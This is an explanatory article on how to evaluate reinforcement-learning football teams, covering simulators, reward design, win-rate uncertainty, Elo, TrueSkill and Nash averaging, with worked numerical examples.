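# Judging how learned football teams play when win rate and Elo do not show it

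## Simulated football and the teams that learn to play it

Simulated football is a computer version of association football in which programs control the players. Researchers use it to study reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, because players must cooperate with teammates while competing against opponents. They usually compare the trained teams by win rate or by a rating such as Elo, which condenses results into one number, but neither measure describes how a team plays.

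Two teams can each win 60 of 100 matches against the same opponents and still play differently. One might pass until a player has a clear shot, while on the other, whoever reaches the ball runs straight at goal. Their results do not show this difference, but counting passes or recording where the players stand would. An evaluator could also put a defender in the runner's path and see whether the runner passes to a free teammate.

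The difference matters to anyone who wants more from the teams than a ranking. A researcher who trained them to study cooperation learns little from the second team, however often it wins. Someone predicting the next match would want to know that an opponent who marks the runner may stop one team but hardly affect the other. A team can also win by exploiting a fault in one opponent. In the simulator Google Research Football, trained teams beat the game's hand-written opponent by charging upfield and leaving it offside.

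### How the teams learn

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, set out the general form of reinforcement learning as a loop. At every step the learning program, or agent, observes the state of the game, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing is the policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of the rewards to come:

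R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. A player may see only part of the state, so in practice the policy maps the player's observations so far to its actions.

The policy is usually a neural network, and one network can control a whole team. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, gave all eleven players copies of the same network, each acting on its own player's observations. The players can still behave differently, since a full-back and a striker face different situations, but they all follow the same learned policy.

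A team in training also needs opponents. The simplest is a fixed, hand-written one, but the team may learn little beyond that opponent's habits. In self-play, the team plays copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Population-based training extends this to a set of policies. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents at once and drew four at random for each two-a-side match, so each agent had to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates as well as beat unfamiliar opponents. When an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 0.47, it could inherit the other's network weights and training settings, with random changes to the settings.

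Song and colleagues instead grew their population by repeatedly training a new policy against a weighted mixture of the existing ones, adding it to the set and measuring its results against the others. Later they also trained "exploiters", policies used only to find weaknesses in the current main team.

### The simulators

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) adapts a publicly available football game into a three-dimensional simulator for programs that learn to play. Two teams of eleven play under most of the ordinary rules, including offsides, corners, fouls, cards and penalties. A match represents 90 minutes of real play in 3,000 steps, which take five minutes at ten steps a second. Players tire and differ in speed and accuracy, but both teams have the same set of players. At each step a player takes one of 19 actions: moving in one of eight directions, making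 one of three kinds of pass, shooting, making a sliding tackle, starting or stopping a dribble, starting or stopping a sprint, stopping movement, or doing nothing.

The game's built-in opponent is a bot that follows hand-written rules. Its difficulty ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher setting makes it react and decide faster. Kurach and colleagues suggest 0.05 for an easy opponent, 0.6 for medium and 0.95 for hard. By default, the game includes randomness, so the same shot can end differently. Comparing two teams fairly therefore requires many matches.

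In the default mode, the policy controls one player at a time, the one on the ball when its team has possession. Another rule-based bot moves the ten teammates, who run towards the ball when the other side has it and move forward with the active player. Part of any pattern an evaluator sees in such a team therefore comes from the bot's rules. The designers also tried an extra action for switching the active player in defence, but removed it after finding that policies tended to use it to hand control back to the built-in behaviour. Song and colleagues used the other mode, where learned policies move all eleven players.

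Few studies in this area have used full matches. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes most earlier work as confined to toy settings with a few players. It identifies TiZero, which trained for 45 days, as the first system claimed to have mastered the eleven-a-side game from scratch. Song and colleagues make a similar claim for their own work. Small settings remain in use, although a team has little chance to show a style in a scenario that ends after one attack. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on three of these settings, including one with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper.

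MuJoCo is a physics engine, software that computes how bodies move under forces, and much of the difficulty in the football games built on it is in controlling the body. In the 2019 version, each side has two players, and each player is a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. A player can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn, and push down to jump. It kicks by spinning hard enough to strike the ball with an arm. It chooses a new action every 0.05 seconds. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Players pass through one another, so they can't foul, and a ball that leaves the pitch is immediately and automatically thrown back in. The game had no built-in bot to compare against, so Liu and colleagues had to measure their teams against other trained teams.

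Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, replaced the spherical player with a humanoid that has 56 controllable joints. The game is still two against two and training matches still last 45 seconds, but play resumes after a goal, the ball bounces back off the edges of the pitch, and handball is legal. The players had to learn to stay on their feet before they could learn football, so in the first stage of training they imitated human movement from about an hour and three quarters of motion-capture recordings. In the second stage they practised following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a set point. In the third stage they played matches, with population-based training, and the two players on a team were copies of one agent.

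Real robots have played football at RoboCup, an international competition, since 1997. Its goal is to field humanoids that can beat the World Cup champions of 2050, as *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) recounts. Much recent work on robot learning concerns movement. *SkillX* (2026), for example, describes a single policy for dribbling, trapping and shooting on a real humanoid. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) reports the first eleven-a-side match between humanoids, at RoboCup 2026. The team's robots had learned to walk, kick and stand up, but they followed hand-written rules for tactics, positions and passes. Learning the whole game remains hard even in RoboCup's two-dimensional simulation. In *R2D-RL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that simulation usable with current training methods. After 30 million steps, their best baseline lost to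 a rule-based team by an average of 10.6 goals a match, though they expect full matches to need longer training or extra techniques.

### Why a reward for goals leaves the style open

In Google Research Football the standard reward is +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. Without discounting, the rewards of a whole match add up to the goal difference, so training looks for the policy π with the highest

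J(π) = E[goals scored − goals conceded].

This expression does not include passes. If the passing team and the running team have the same expected goal difference, they also have the same expected reward, so neither has an incentive to play like the other.

Training for the humanoid players had an even coarser goal: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Its expected value is P(win) − P(loss). The expected score that evaluators use counts a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, so it equals (1 + P(win) − P(loss))/2, the same quantity on another scale. An evaluator who reports only the expected score is measuring what training aimed to maximize, perhaps against new opponents. Liu and colleagues write that this reward gives "no direct information on how to play football well".

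Discounting slightly favours a quick run over a patient build-up. With γ = 0.99, a goal that comes fifty steps later counts only about 0.61 as much. Song and colleagues got their most stable training with γ = 1, which removes this effect.

Goals are also rare early in training, so researchers often add shaping rewards, which are small rewards for progress. The one supplied with Google Research Football divides the opponent's side of the pitch into ten regions by distance from goal and gives the team 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each. If the team scores, it receives whatever remains of these rewards. This helps a team get near the goal, but the total is 1 whether one player dribbles through all ten regions or several players pass the ball through them.

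In the 2019 MuJoCo game, players received shaping rewards for their speed towards the ball and for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. The first reward alone would send both teammates after the ball. Liu and colleagues let population-based training adjust the weights according to match results, and the relative weight on chasing the ball soon fell. Their teams progressed from random movement to ball chasing and then to signs of cooperation, including passes, although they received no reward for passing. Teamwork can therefore emerge from a reward for goals, but that reward does not guarantee it, and a high win rate does not prove that a team cooperates.

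Rewarding good team play directly is difficult because someone has to define it as a number. Two defenders can collect a bonus for completed passes by passing back and forth all match, and players can collect a bonus for spreading out by standing in the corners. If all eleven players share the reward for a goal, it does not show whose run opened the space. Liu and colleagues call it challenging to design shaping rewards that produce the cooperation a designer wants, and Song and colleagues describe tuning rewards towards a sophisticated strategy as "extremely hard" and computationally demanding. Song and colleagues did mix rewards in different proportions to get different styles, expecting for example that a reward based on the distances between players could produce a high press. Such a reward only encourages a press, so someone still has to watch or measure the matches to find out whether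 it appeared.

### What counts as a strategy

In game theory, a strategy is any complete rule for acting. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which tests its training method partly on Google Research Football, uses the word in this sense. It defines a strategy as a probability for each action after every possible history of observations and actions, which is the same thing as a policy. By this standard, a team that shoots slightly more often from the left has a new strategy, and two separately trained teams will almost never share one. The definition works in proofs, but it is too fine-grained for judging whether two teams play alike.

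Sports science has a more useful idea. Hewitt, Greenham and Norton (2016), in *Game style in soccer*, observed that coaches and analysts constantly referred to game style without having defined it. They defined it as the characteristic pattern of play that a team repeats in particular situations, regularly enough that measurements of it stay fairly stable. A learned team's strategy can be defined in much the same way, as a regular pattern of joint behaviour that depends on the situation. For example, a midfielder might move into space whenever a defender closes on the ball carrier, who then tends to pass there. One such pass would not count as a strategy, and neither would a single player's habit of shooting from distance. The definition does not refer to plans or intentions inside the network, so an evaluator can test for a strategy using what the players do.

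How well a team carries out its approach is separate from the approach itself. Two teams may both try to play the ball wide under pressure, but one may keep missing its passes. The B-Human robots show this difference almost in isolation, because they kept much the same approach to team play while gaining new skills. Hasselbring and colleagues built on team-play software from an earlier, much smaller robot, and they credit their 2026 wins partly to new walking and kicking skills, which made that software effective.

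The simulators differ in how easily an evaluator can separate strategy from skill. In Google Research Football, a pass is one action and the game engine does the kicking, so a low pass count mostly reflects how seldom the team chooses to pass. A MuJoCo humanoid has to balance, reach the ball and kick it with a body of 56 joints, so a low pass count may only mean that it cannot kick straight. Strategy and skill cannot be separated completely because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a pass depends as much on the players' shared understanding of the situation as on precise control of their movements.

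## Rating teams by results: win rate, Elo and TrueSkill

Evaluators usually start comparing trained teams by playing matches against chosen opponents and recording the scores. In Google Research Football, the most convenient opponent is the built-in bot. Two laboratories can compare their results against it if they use the same difficulty setting and the same kind of match. Other trained teams provide more varied opposition, but the results then depend on which teams are in the pool.

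For each match, the evaluator should record the winner, both policies, the training run that produced each policy, the bot's difficulty, the length of the match and the goals on each side. An evaluator who saves only the wins can't work out the other details afterwards.

### What a win rate depends on

A win rate is the share of matches a team wins, and it depends on which opponents the team played. For example, in Liu and colleagues' 2019 MuJoCo game, one version of their training method produced the team with the highest Elo rating in a tournament among their own trained teams, but another version eventually did better against three fixed evaluation teams.

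A published win rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the evaluator treated draws. Suppose a team wins 40 matches out of 100, draws 40 and loses 20. Its win rate is 40%, or 67% if the evaluator leaves out the draws. Its expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, is 60%. Liu and colleagues also give percentages for "wins or draws", which would be 80% here.

Match length also affects win rate, because the stronger team is more likely to finish ahead when more goals are scored. Suppose one team has a 0.6 probability of scoring each goal, regardless of what has happened before. If the first goal ends the match, as in the 2019 MuJoCo game, that team wins 60% of the decided matches. With the same ability, it would win about 68% of matches that ended after five goals in total, and about 75% of those that ended after eleven.

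In Google Research Football's single-attack scenarios, the "win rate" is only the share of attacks that succeed. It can't be compared with a win rate from full matches, where the team also has to defend and win the ball back.

### How far chance moves a win rate

Even a fixed pair of teams will rarely produce the same win rate twice. If a team's true chance of winning is p and its n matches are independent, the standard error of the measured win rate is

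√(p(1 − p)/n),

and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 paper that proposes a training method called EMTC, computes win rates from 80 episodes. At p = 0.5 the standard error is √(0.25/80) = 0.056, which makes the margin about 11 percentage points either way. A team that wins half its matches in the long run could easily show 42% or 58%.

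The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of matches, from about 5 percentage points for 400 matches to 3 for 1,000 and 1 for 10,000. Simulation can make such large samples practical. Liu and colleagues collected a million matches among ten teams. If these were spread evenly, each of the 45 pairs would have about 22,000 matches and a margin of less than 0.7 points. The formula fails when the win rate is near 0% or 100%. After 80 wins in 80 matches it gives an error of zero, but a team with a true win rate of 97% would win all 80 about one time in eleven.

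The 80 episodes in the EMTC paper also come from five separate training runs, with 16 episodes for each. Training the same method again from a different random start produces a different policy, which may be better or worse. If the five policies' true win rates had a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 50%, the margin of error for the method as a whole would be about 14 points rather than 11. For any one of the five trained teams, 16 episodes leave a margin of almost 25 points. An evaluator judging how a particular team plays should therefore check how many matches that team played, which may be far fewer than the paper's total.

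The published win rates are also hard to reconcile with the stated 80 episodes, 16 in each of five runs. In the harder of two counterattack scenarios, one version of EMTC has a final win rate of 62.6 ± 2.5%, which the paper labels as a mean and standard deviation across runs. With 16 episodes per run, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 12 points. In another scenario the win rate is 94.5%, which 80 episodes cannot produce, since 75 wins make 93.75% and 76 make 95%. The final figures probably average over more episodes, perhaps from several evaluations late in training, but their margin of error remains uncertain.

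This matters for the comparisons. The paper builds EMTC on two existing algorithms and sets each version against an earlier method, EMU, built on the same algorithm. In the harder counterattack scenario EMTC leads by 62.6% to 37.9% with one algorithm and by 48.0% to 34.8% with the other. With 80 episodes behind every figure, the margin on such a difference would be about 15 points, so the first lead would be safely outside it and the second would not. (Showing that two teams have the same win rate is harder still, and generally takes more matches.)

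### Goal difference

A win rate also ignores the score. A 1–0 win and a 5–4 win each count as one win, though the first may have been a tight match with few chances and the second an open one in which neither side could defend. Goal difference, which is goals scored minus goals conceded, doesn't separate them either, because it is +1 both times. The evaluator has to record goals scored and goals conceded separately. If one team averages one scored and none conceded, and another averages five and four, the contrast is a reason to look at how each of them defends.

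Goal difference is most useful when one side nearly always wins. A team that loses every match has a win rate of zero whether it loses by one goal or by ten, so its win rate doesn't show early progress. Goal difference is therefore helpful for a team like the RoboCup baseline of Qin and colleagues, which loses by an average of 10.6 goals. However, a few lopsided scores can dominate the average. A team that loses four matches 0–1 and wins the fifth 6–0 has an average goal difference of +0.4 and a win rate of 20%.

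Expected goal difference and expected score can favour different decisions. Suppose a team leads 1–0 near the end and could open up the game, with each side equally likely to score the next goal. Its expected goal difference stays the same, but its expected score falls, because another goal would either extend a lead that is already enough or turn a win into a draw. A team trained on Google Research Football's standard reward therefore has no reason to protect the lead. This conflict never arises in the 2019 MuJoCo game, which has at most one goal, so a goal difference of +1, 0 or −1 always corresponds to a win, draw or loss.

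### What papers of 2025 and 2026 publish

Recent work on Google Research Football still relies heavily on results. Three papers show some of the range, though they are too few to describe the whole field. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports win rates throughout training and at the end for three attacking scenarios. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) measured how often the attackers scored in one of the same scenarios, which has three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. An attempt ended with a goal, a loss of possession or the ball going out of play.

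Huang and colleagues limited how far each player could see and let the players send one another messages. During training, each player also practised predicting how the others would move and what rewards they would receive. Teams trained with the full method scored in 83.64% of attempts. Without the reward predictions the figure was 72.97%, without the movement predictions 19.14%, and with neither 8.35%. Learning to predict movement evidently helped these teams a great deal, but the success rates do not show how. It may have led to more passes, better positions or earlier shots.

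Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, tested five-a-side teams against the hard built-in bot over full matches of 3,000 steps. During training, people watched the teams play and commented, for example that players should run into space, and a language model turned the comments into extra rewards. The paper plots win rate and goal difference beside three behavioural statistics: total movement, good shots and interceptions. Wang and colleagues report that their method beat the standard ones on most of these measures, and they interpret total movement as a sign of spatial coordination. That interpretation needs more support, since a team whose players all chase the ball also covers a lot of ground. Still, readers can check the claim that the players learned to cooperate against these statistics, which they could not do with win rate alone.

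All three papers compare training methods by their results on the game's own set tasks, so a plain percentage is enough. But an evaluator with many teams that play one another needs a way to rank them.

### Elo

Elo, which began as a rating system for chess, gives each team one number. If team A has rating r_A and team B has rating r_B, A's expected score against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)).

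Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. Only differences matter, so adding 50 points to every team changes nothing. After each match the evaluator moves A's rating towards the result:

new r_A = r_A + K(S − E_A).

Here S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

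If team A is rated 1,100, team B is rated 1,000 and K = 20, A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, it gains 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points, which puts the teams at 1,107.2 and 992.8. If they draw, A loses 2.8 points, because a draw scores 0.5, less than the expected 0.64. If A is defeated, it loses 12.8 points. If A wins 64% of these matches and loses the rest, its gains and losses cancel on average and its rating settles.

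A large K lets a rating follow a team that is improving quickly, but also makes it jump with every lucky result. Liu and colleagues chose K = 0.1 because results in their game were so random. With that setting, A's win would have earned it 0.036 points. In their two-a-side matches, they averaged the two players' ratings to get the team's rating.

When the policies have stopped changing, the evaluator can fit all the ratings at once instead. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, define the settled Elo ratings as the ones that minimise the total prediction error over the payoff matrix. For an observed score P and a predicted score Q, the error is

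−P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q),

where log is the natural logarithm. At the minimum, each team's predicted scores add up to its actual total. It follows that if every pair of teams counts equally, Elo puts the teams in the same order as their average scores. The fitting earns its keep when the schedule is uneven, because it then allows for the strength of the opponents each team has met.

### TrueSkill

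An Elo rating is a single number that does not show whether it is based on three matches or three thousand. TrueSkill, introduced in 2006, keeps two numbers for each team: a mean μ, which is the best estimate of the team's skill, and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty in that estimate. It models a team's performance in a match as its skill plus random noise with standard deviation β, and assumes that the team with the higher performance wins.

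In the simplest version, which leaves out draws, a win by A over B changes A's mean to

μ_A + (σ_A²/c)v, where c² = 2β² + σ_A² + σ_B².

The factor v is larger when the result is more surprising. It equals φ(t)/Φ(t), where t = (μ_A − μ_B)/c, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. B's mean falls by (σ_B²/c)v, and the uncertainties of both teams' ratings shrink.

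By convention, a new team starts with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. When two new teams meet, v is about 0.80. The winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties drop to about 7.2. If the winner is instead an established team with a mean of 25 but an uncertainty of only 1, its mean rises by less than 0.1, while the newcomer's falls by 5.4. The newcomer's mean changes more because its rating was much less certain before the match.

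TrueSkill suits a population in which some teams have played thousands of matches and others have just arrived. One study of passing networks used it to rate 15 football agents. Its uncertainty, σ, measures how precisely the matches have determined a team's skill, assuming that skill is a single quantity. With enough matches, σ becomes small even for a team that reliably beats one style of opponent and loses to another.

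### Why evaluators keep using ratings

Ratings are easy to produce because the simulator records the score of every match, and nobody has to watch the play or decide what counts as a good pass. They also require fewer matches. In the training matches of Liu and colleagues, the 32 players could form 107,880 different line-ups, and estimating a separate win rate for each would be impractical. Elo summarises the population in 32 numbers, which can also be used to predict results for line-ups that have never met.

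Ratings also measure the result that training aims for. Liu and colleagues chose Elo because they ultimately cared about success against other players. They used it to calculate the expected win rates that decided which players could copy others. Their threshold, an expected win rate of 0.47, corresponds to trailing by about 21 Elo points.

Bertrand and colleagues observe that even in games with known cycles, such as the strategy game StarCraft II, the better player can usually be expected to beat any opponent the weaker player beats. A single scale can therefore rank teams fairly when they differ widely in strength, but it is less dependable among the closely matched teams that evaluators most often want to tell apart.

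### What one number leaves out

Ten teams form 45 pairs, each with its own expected score. Ten Elo ratings have only nine independent differences between them, so they can reproduce all 45 scores only if the scores follow a strict pattern. Bertrand and colleagues call this pattern additivity. Write logit(P) for log(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. Elo requires

logit(P_AC) = logit(P_AB) + logit(P_BC),

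where P_AB is A's expected score against B. If A scores 0.64 against B, and B scores 0.64 against C, then A must score 0.76 against C. In football it might not. C could defend in a way that happens to trouble A, and no choice of three ratings would fit all three results.

Elo can rank teams in the wrong order even when their results contain no cycle. Bertrand and colleagues describe three players, where the first beats both others and the second beats the third. Suppose the first team scores 0.55 against each opponent, and the second scores 0.95 against the third. Their average scores are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.25, respectively. Elo ranks the teams by these averages, so it places the second team about 77 points above the first. It therefore predicts that the second team will score 0.61 against the first, when the true figure is 0.45.

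The second team is the better choice for winning the next match against a random opponent from this pool, while the first is better for someone who wants a team that no opponent in the pool tends to beat. The rating only helps with the first of these choices. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, which is enough to rank the teams in this example correctly, and they report that this method predicts better than Elo on data from real games.

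All this concerns the step from the payoff matrix to the rating. The evaluator has already discarded the details of play by recording each match only as a win, a draw or a loss. Adding a second number or an uncertainty estimate to each team's rating cannot recover them.

### How duplicate opponents change a ranking

A rating also depends on how many opponents of each kind are in the pool. Suppose three teams play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so every average score is 1/2. If a second scissors team joins, rock still loses to paper but beats two scissors teams, so its average rises to 2/3. Paper beats rock but loses to both scissors teams, so its average drops to 1/3. Each scissors team wins once, loses once and draws with the other, so its average stays at 1/2.

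| Team | Average score among three teams | Average score with a second scissors team | Elo relative to scissors, with the second scissors team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 2/3 | +92 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/3 | −92 |
| Scissors (each) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

No team has changed how it plays, but the fitted Elo ratings now put rock about 183 points above paper. That gap predicts that rock will score 0.74 against paper, although rock loses to paper every time. More matches would not help, because the error comes from the choice of opponents, not from chance.

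*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) counts agents as clones if they perform alike, even if they are not exact copies, and shows that Elo's prediction error can grow very quickly as clones join the pool. With learned football teams, it is easy to add clones by accident. An evaluator might save five versions of a team from the same training run, all of which leave the same gap behind their full-backs. An opponent that has learned to attack that gap then gets credit for five wins, though it has shown only one skill. Liu and colleagues also found a rock-paper-scissors cycle among three of the ten football teams in their tournament.

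## Nash averaging and rankings that allow for cycles

Results are non-transitive when they form a cycle, such as when team A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. No ranking can order all three pairs correctly, because whichever team it puts first tends to lose to one of the others. Elo still produces a ranking, but the ratings alone don't show the cycle.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, a rating method that allows for cycles and isn't distorted by duplicate opponents. It measures a team's results against one particular mixture of the pool, chosen so that no team beats the mixture on average, instead of averaging them over the whole pool. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in a game from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

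### From match results to a rating

The evaluator starts with the payoff matrix, in which p_ij is team i's chance of beating team j, and converts every entry to log-odds, a_ij = logit(p_ij). An even match has log-odds of 0, a 60% chance of winning gives 0.41, and a 90% chance gives 2.20. The loser's log-odds are the same number with a minus sign. (A team that has won every match against another has infinite log-odds, so in practice the evaluator has to keep the estimates slightly away from 0 and 1.)

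Now imagine two managers who each enter one team from the pool in a match, without knowing the other's choice. A manager may choose at random, giving each team a fixed share of the probability. If the first manager uses shares p and the second uses shares q, the first manager's payoff is the expected log-odds of winning:

Σ_i Σ_j p_i a_ij q_j.

If one team is the favourite against every other, both managers should always enter it. In rock-paper-scissors, a manager who always enters rock will lose to anyone who notices, so the only safe choice is to give each team a share of 1/3. Every pool has at least one safe set of shares, called a Nash equilibrium, which on average breaks even or better against anything the other manager does.

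There can be more than one. If two teams are exactly level with each other and beat everyone else, any split between them is safe. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, which spreads the shares as evenly as possible, and they prove that there is only one of these. Writing its shares as p*, the rating of team i is its expected log-odds against the mixture:

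n_i = Σ_j a_ij p*_j.

Every team with a positive share is rated 0. No team can be rated higher, because a manager could then gain by entering that team more often, and the shares would not be an equilibrium.

Duplicating a team does not change these ratings. Suppose a team has a share of 0.2 and the evaluator adds an exact copy of it. Every other team still faces the same opposition and keeps its rating, no matter how a manager splits the 0.2 between the two copies. The maximum-entropy rule gives each copy 0.1. In a rock-paper-scissors example from Balduzzi and colleagues, each favourite wins about 99% of the time, and every team has a rating of 0 both before and after one of them is duplicated.

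### Three teams from the MuJoCo tournament

In 2019 Liu and colleagues applied Nash averaging to the results of their million-match tournament among ten teams trained by various methods. They did this to choose opponents for testing new teams. Only three of the ten, which they labelled A, B and C, received positive shares.

| Match | First team won or drew | First team's expected score according to Elo | Log-odds if no match was drawn |
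|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 59.7% | 40.4% | 0.393 |
| B against C | 71.1% | 52.2% | 0.900 |
| C against A | 65.3% | 57.5% | 0.632 |

Elo ranked B first of the ten with 1084.27 points, while C had 1068.85 and A was only fifth with 1016.48. These ratings made B the favourite against A, although A won or drew 59.7% of their matches. Liu and colleagues write that, based on the ratings, they would have expected B to beat A 62% of the time. The standard formula gives 59.6% for a gap of 67.79 points, and 62% would need a gap of about 85, but B is the favourite at either figure.

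The percentages in the table do not prove that there is a cycle, because they count every draw as a full win for the first team, which an expected score does not. B won 40.3% of its matches against A. If 10% of those matches were draws, A won 49.7% and was the better side, but if 25% were draws, A won only 34.7% and B was better. The first team won more matches than the second only if the draw rate was below 19.4% for A against B, 42.2% for B against C and 30.6% for C against A.

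The expected goal difference, which Liu and colleagues plot for each pair, is the better evidence. A match in this game has at most one goal, so the expected goal difference equals the proportion of wins minus the proportion of losses. The cycle holds only if this difference is positive for A against B, B against C and C against A.

The three positive shares in the equilibrium also imply a cycle, provided that Liu and colleagues counted a draw as half a win in the payoff matrix, as they did for Elo. Three teams can all have positive shares only if they form a cycle or if all three matches are exactly even. If A beat both B and C, for instance, a manager would have no reason to enter either of them.

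The shares are easy to work out by hand if we pretend that there were no draws. Let a, b and c be the shares of the three teams. Each team has to break even against the mixture, so its gains against the team it beats must cancel its losses against the team that beats it:

- for A, 0.393b = 0.632c
- for B, 0.900c = 0.393a
- for C, 0.632a = 0.900b

Together with a + b + c = 1, these give a ≈ 0.47, b ≈ 0.33 and c ≈ 0.20. Each team's share is proportional to the log-odds of the match between the other two. Although Elo ranked A below both B and C, A has the largest share here because B beats C so heavily that it takes a large share of A to offset B's advantage.

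Liu and colleagues describe a matrix of win rates rather than log-odds. This makes little difference here, since win rates minus a half give shares of 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21. Draws could matter much more. If 10% of the matches in every pair were draws, the shares would be 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15. At 20%, B would have a slight edge over A as well as its lead over C, so its share would be 1.

It is also possible to measure how much of these results is due to the cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues split the log-odds of each match into a transitive part, which is the difference between the two teams' average log-odds, and a cyclic remainder. Again ignoring draws, the averages are −0.08 for A, 0.17 for B and −0.09 for C, so the transitive part is never more than 0.26. The remainder is 0.64 in all three matches, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. Between two otherwise equal teams, that would be enough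 for one to win about 66% of the time. An average does put B on top, but it does so on the basis of the smaller part of the data. (A remainder alone does not prove a cycle, since Elo can also fail to fit results that contain none.)

From then on, Liu and colleagues tested new teams against A, B and C. A new team's score was its expected goal difference against each of them, weighted by the equilibrium shares, so a score of 0 meant that it was expected to score as many goals as it conceded against the mixture. They also added an opponent that moved at random, with a weight of zero, to track progress early in training.

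The choice of opponents affected Liu and colleagues' conclusions. The new team with the highest Elo had more mixed results against A, B and C, so the researchers inferred that their training population was less diverse than these three evaluators. Policies with a memory of earlier play also seemed to do worse than policies without one. The researchers suggested that the policies with memory might have overfitted to the players they had trained with.

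### Selecting agents during training

Population-based training produces duplicates by design, because an agent that inherits another's network is identical to it until further training separates them. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned that duplicates could distort training guided by Elo. The 2019 MuJoCo study used Elo to guide its training, but Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging for their humanoid players in 2021.

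They trained 16 agents together and counted wins and losses for every pair, gradually giving older results less weight because the agents were still learning. A draw went into both counts. If it added a full point to each, a record of 40 wins, 40 draws and 20 losses would become 80 against 60, or 57%, compared with an expected score of 60% when a draw counts as half a win. Counting draws this way moves a result closer to even but never changes which agent is ahead.

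From these counts, Liu and colleagues calculated the equilibrium mixture of agents and rated each agent by its expected win rate against that mixture. Every agent with a positive share of the mixture had a rating of 0.5, the highest possible. At intervals, they replaced the lowest-rated agent's network and some of its training settings with those of another agent chosen at random. The many ties at 0.5 did not matter because the procedure only had to find the weakest agent.

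Agents trained against opponents drawn with equal probability from the whole population, not according to the equilibrium mixture, but whether an agent kept its place depended on its results against that mixture. To report progress, Liu and colleagues used Elo instead, calculated from matches against 13 fixed teams that took no part in training.

### How far to trust the equilibrium

The ratings depend heavily on which teams are in the pool. If the pool held only the three MuJoCo teams, still ignoring draws, removing C would make A the best team and give it the whole share. Removing A would do the same for B, and removing B would do the same for C. Nash averaging corrects for having too many opponents of one kind, but it can't correct for a kind of opponent missing from the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues summarise this as "garbage in, garbage out" and expect the method to work best with a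 diverse pool.

The method also ignores most opponents once it has found the strongest ones. In the earlier example, Elo misordered three teams, where the first scored 0.55 against each of the others and the second scored 0.95 against the third. Nash averaging gives the first team the whole share and a rating of 0. The other two teams both get −0.20, because each scores 0.45 against the first team and the second team's 0.95 against the third doesn't count. An evaluator can therefore use Nash averaging here to find the unbeaten team, but not to rank all three.

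*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* makes a similar criticism, that the assessment may rest on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available. In the ten-team MuJoCo tournament, the ratings depend only on the 24 of 45 pairings that involved A, B or C. If the million matches were spread evenly across the pairings, about 467,000 would have no effect. The paper also points out that a method which ignores copies does not let the evaluator give one task more weight than another. Someone preparing a team for a league of weak, defensive opponents would want those opponents to count for more, but Nash averaging would probably give them no weight.

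Small errors in the results can also have large effects. Suppose A scores 82% against B, B scores 82% against C, and C scores 50.5% against A. These results barely form a cycle. A and C each have a share of almost 0.50, B has less than 0.01, and all three have a rating of 0. If C's score against A falls to 49.5%, A beats both of the others and its share rises to 1. C's rating hardly changes, but B's drops to −1.5, although none of B's results have changed.

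It would take about 38,000 matches between A and C to be reasonably sure that a score of 50.5% reflected a true score above 50%. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if no entry in the matrix of log-odds is wrong by more than ε, no team can beat the calculated mixture by more than ε on average. The mixture therefore remains hard to beat, but the shares and the ratings can still change sharply. An evaluator can check for such changes by resampling the recorded matches, solving for the equilibrium again each time, and reporting how often each team has a positive share.

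### Other methods that allow for cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a version of Elo that can predict the results of individual matches in a cycle. In its simplest form, each team has a rating r and two further numbers, u and v, and the predicted log-odds of team i beating team j are

r_i − r_j + u_i v_j − v_i u_j.

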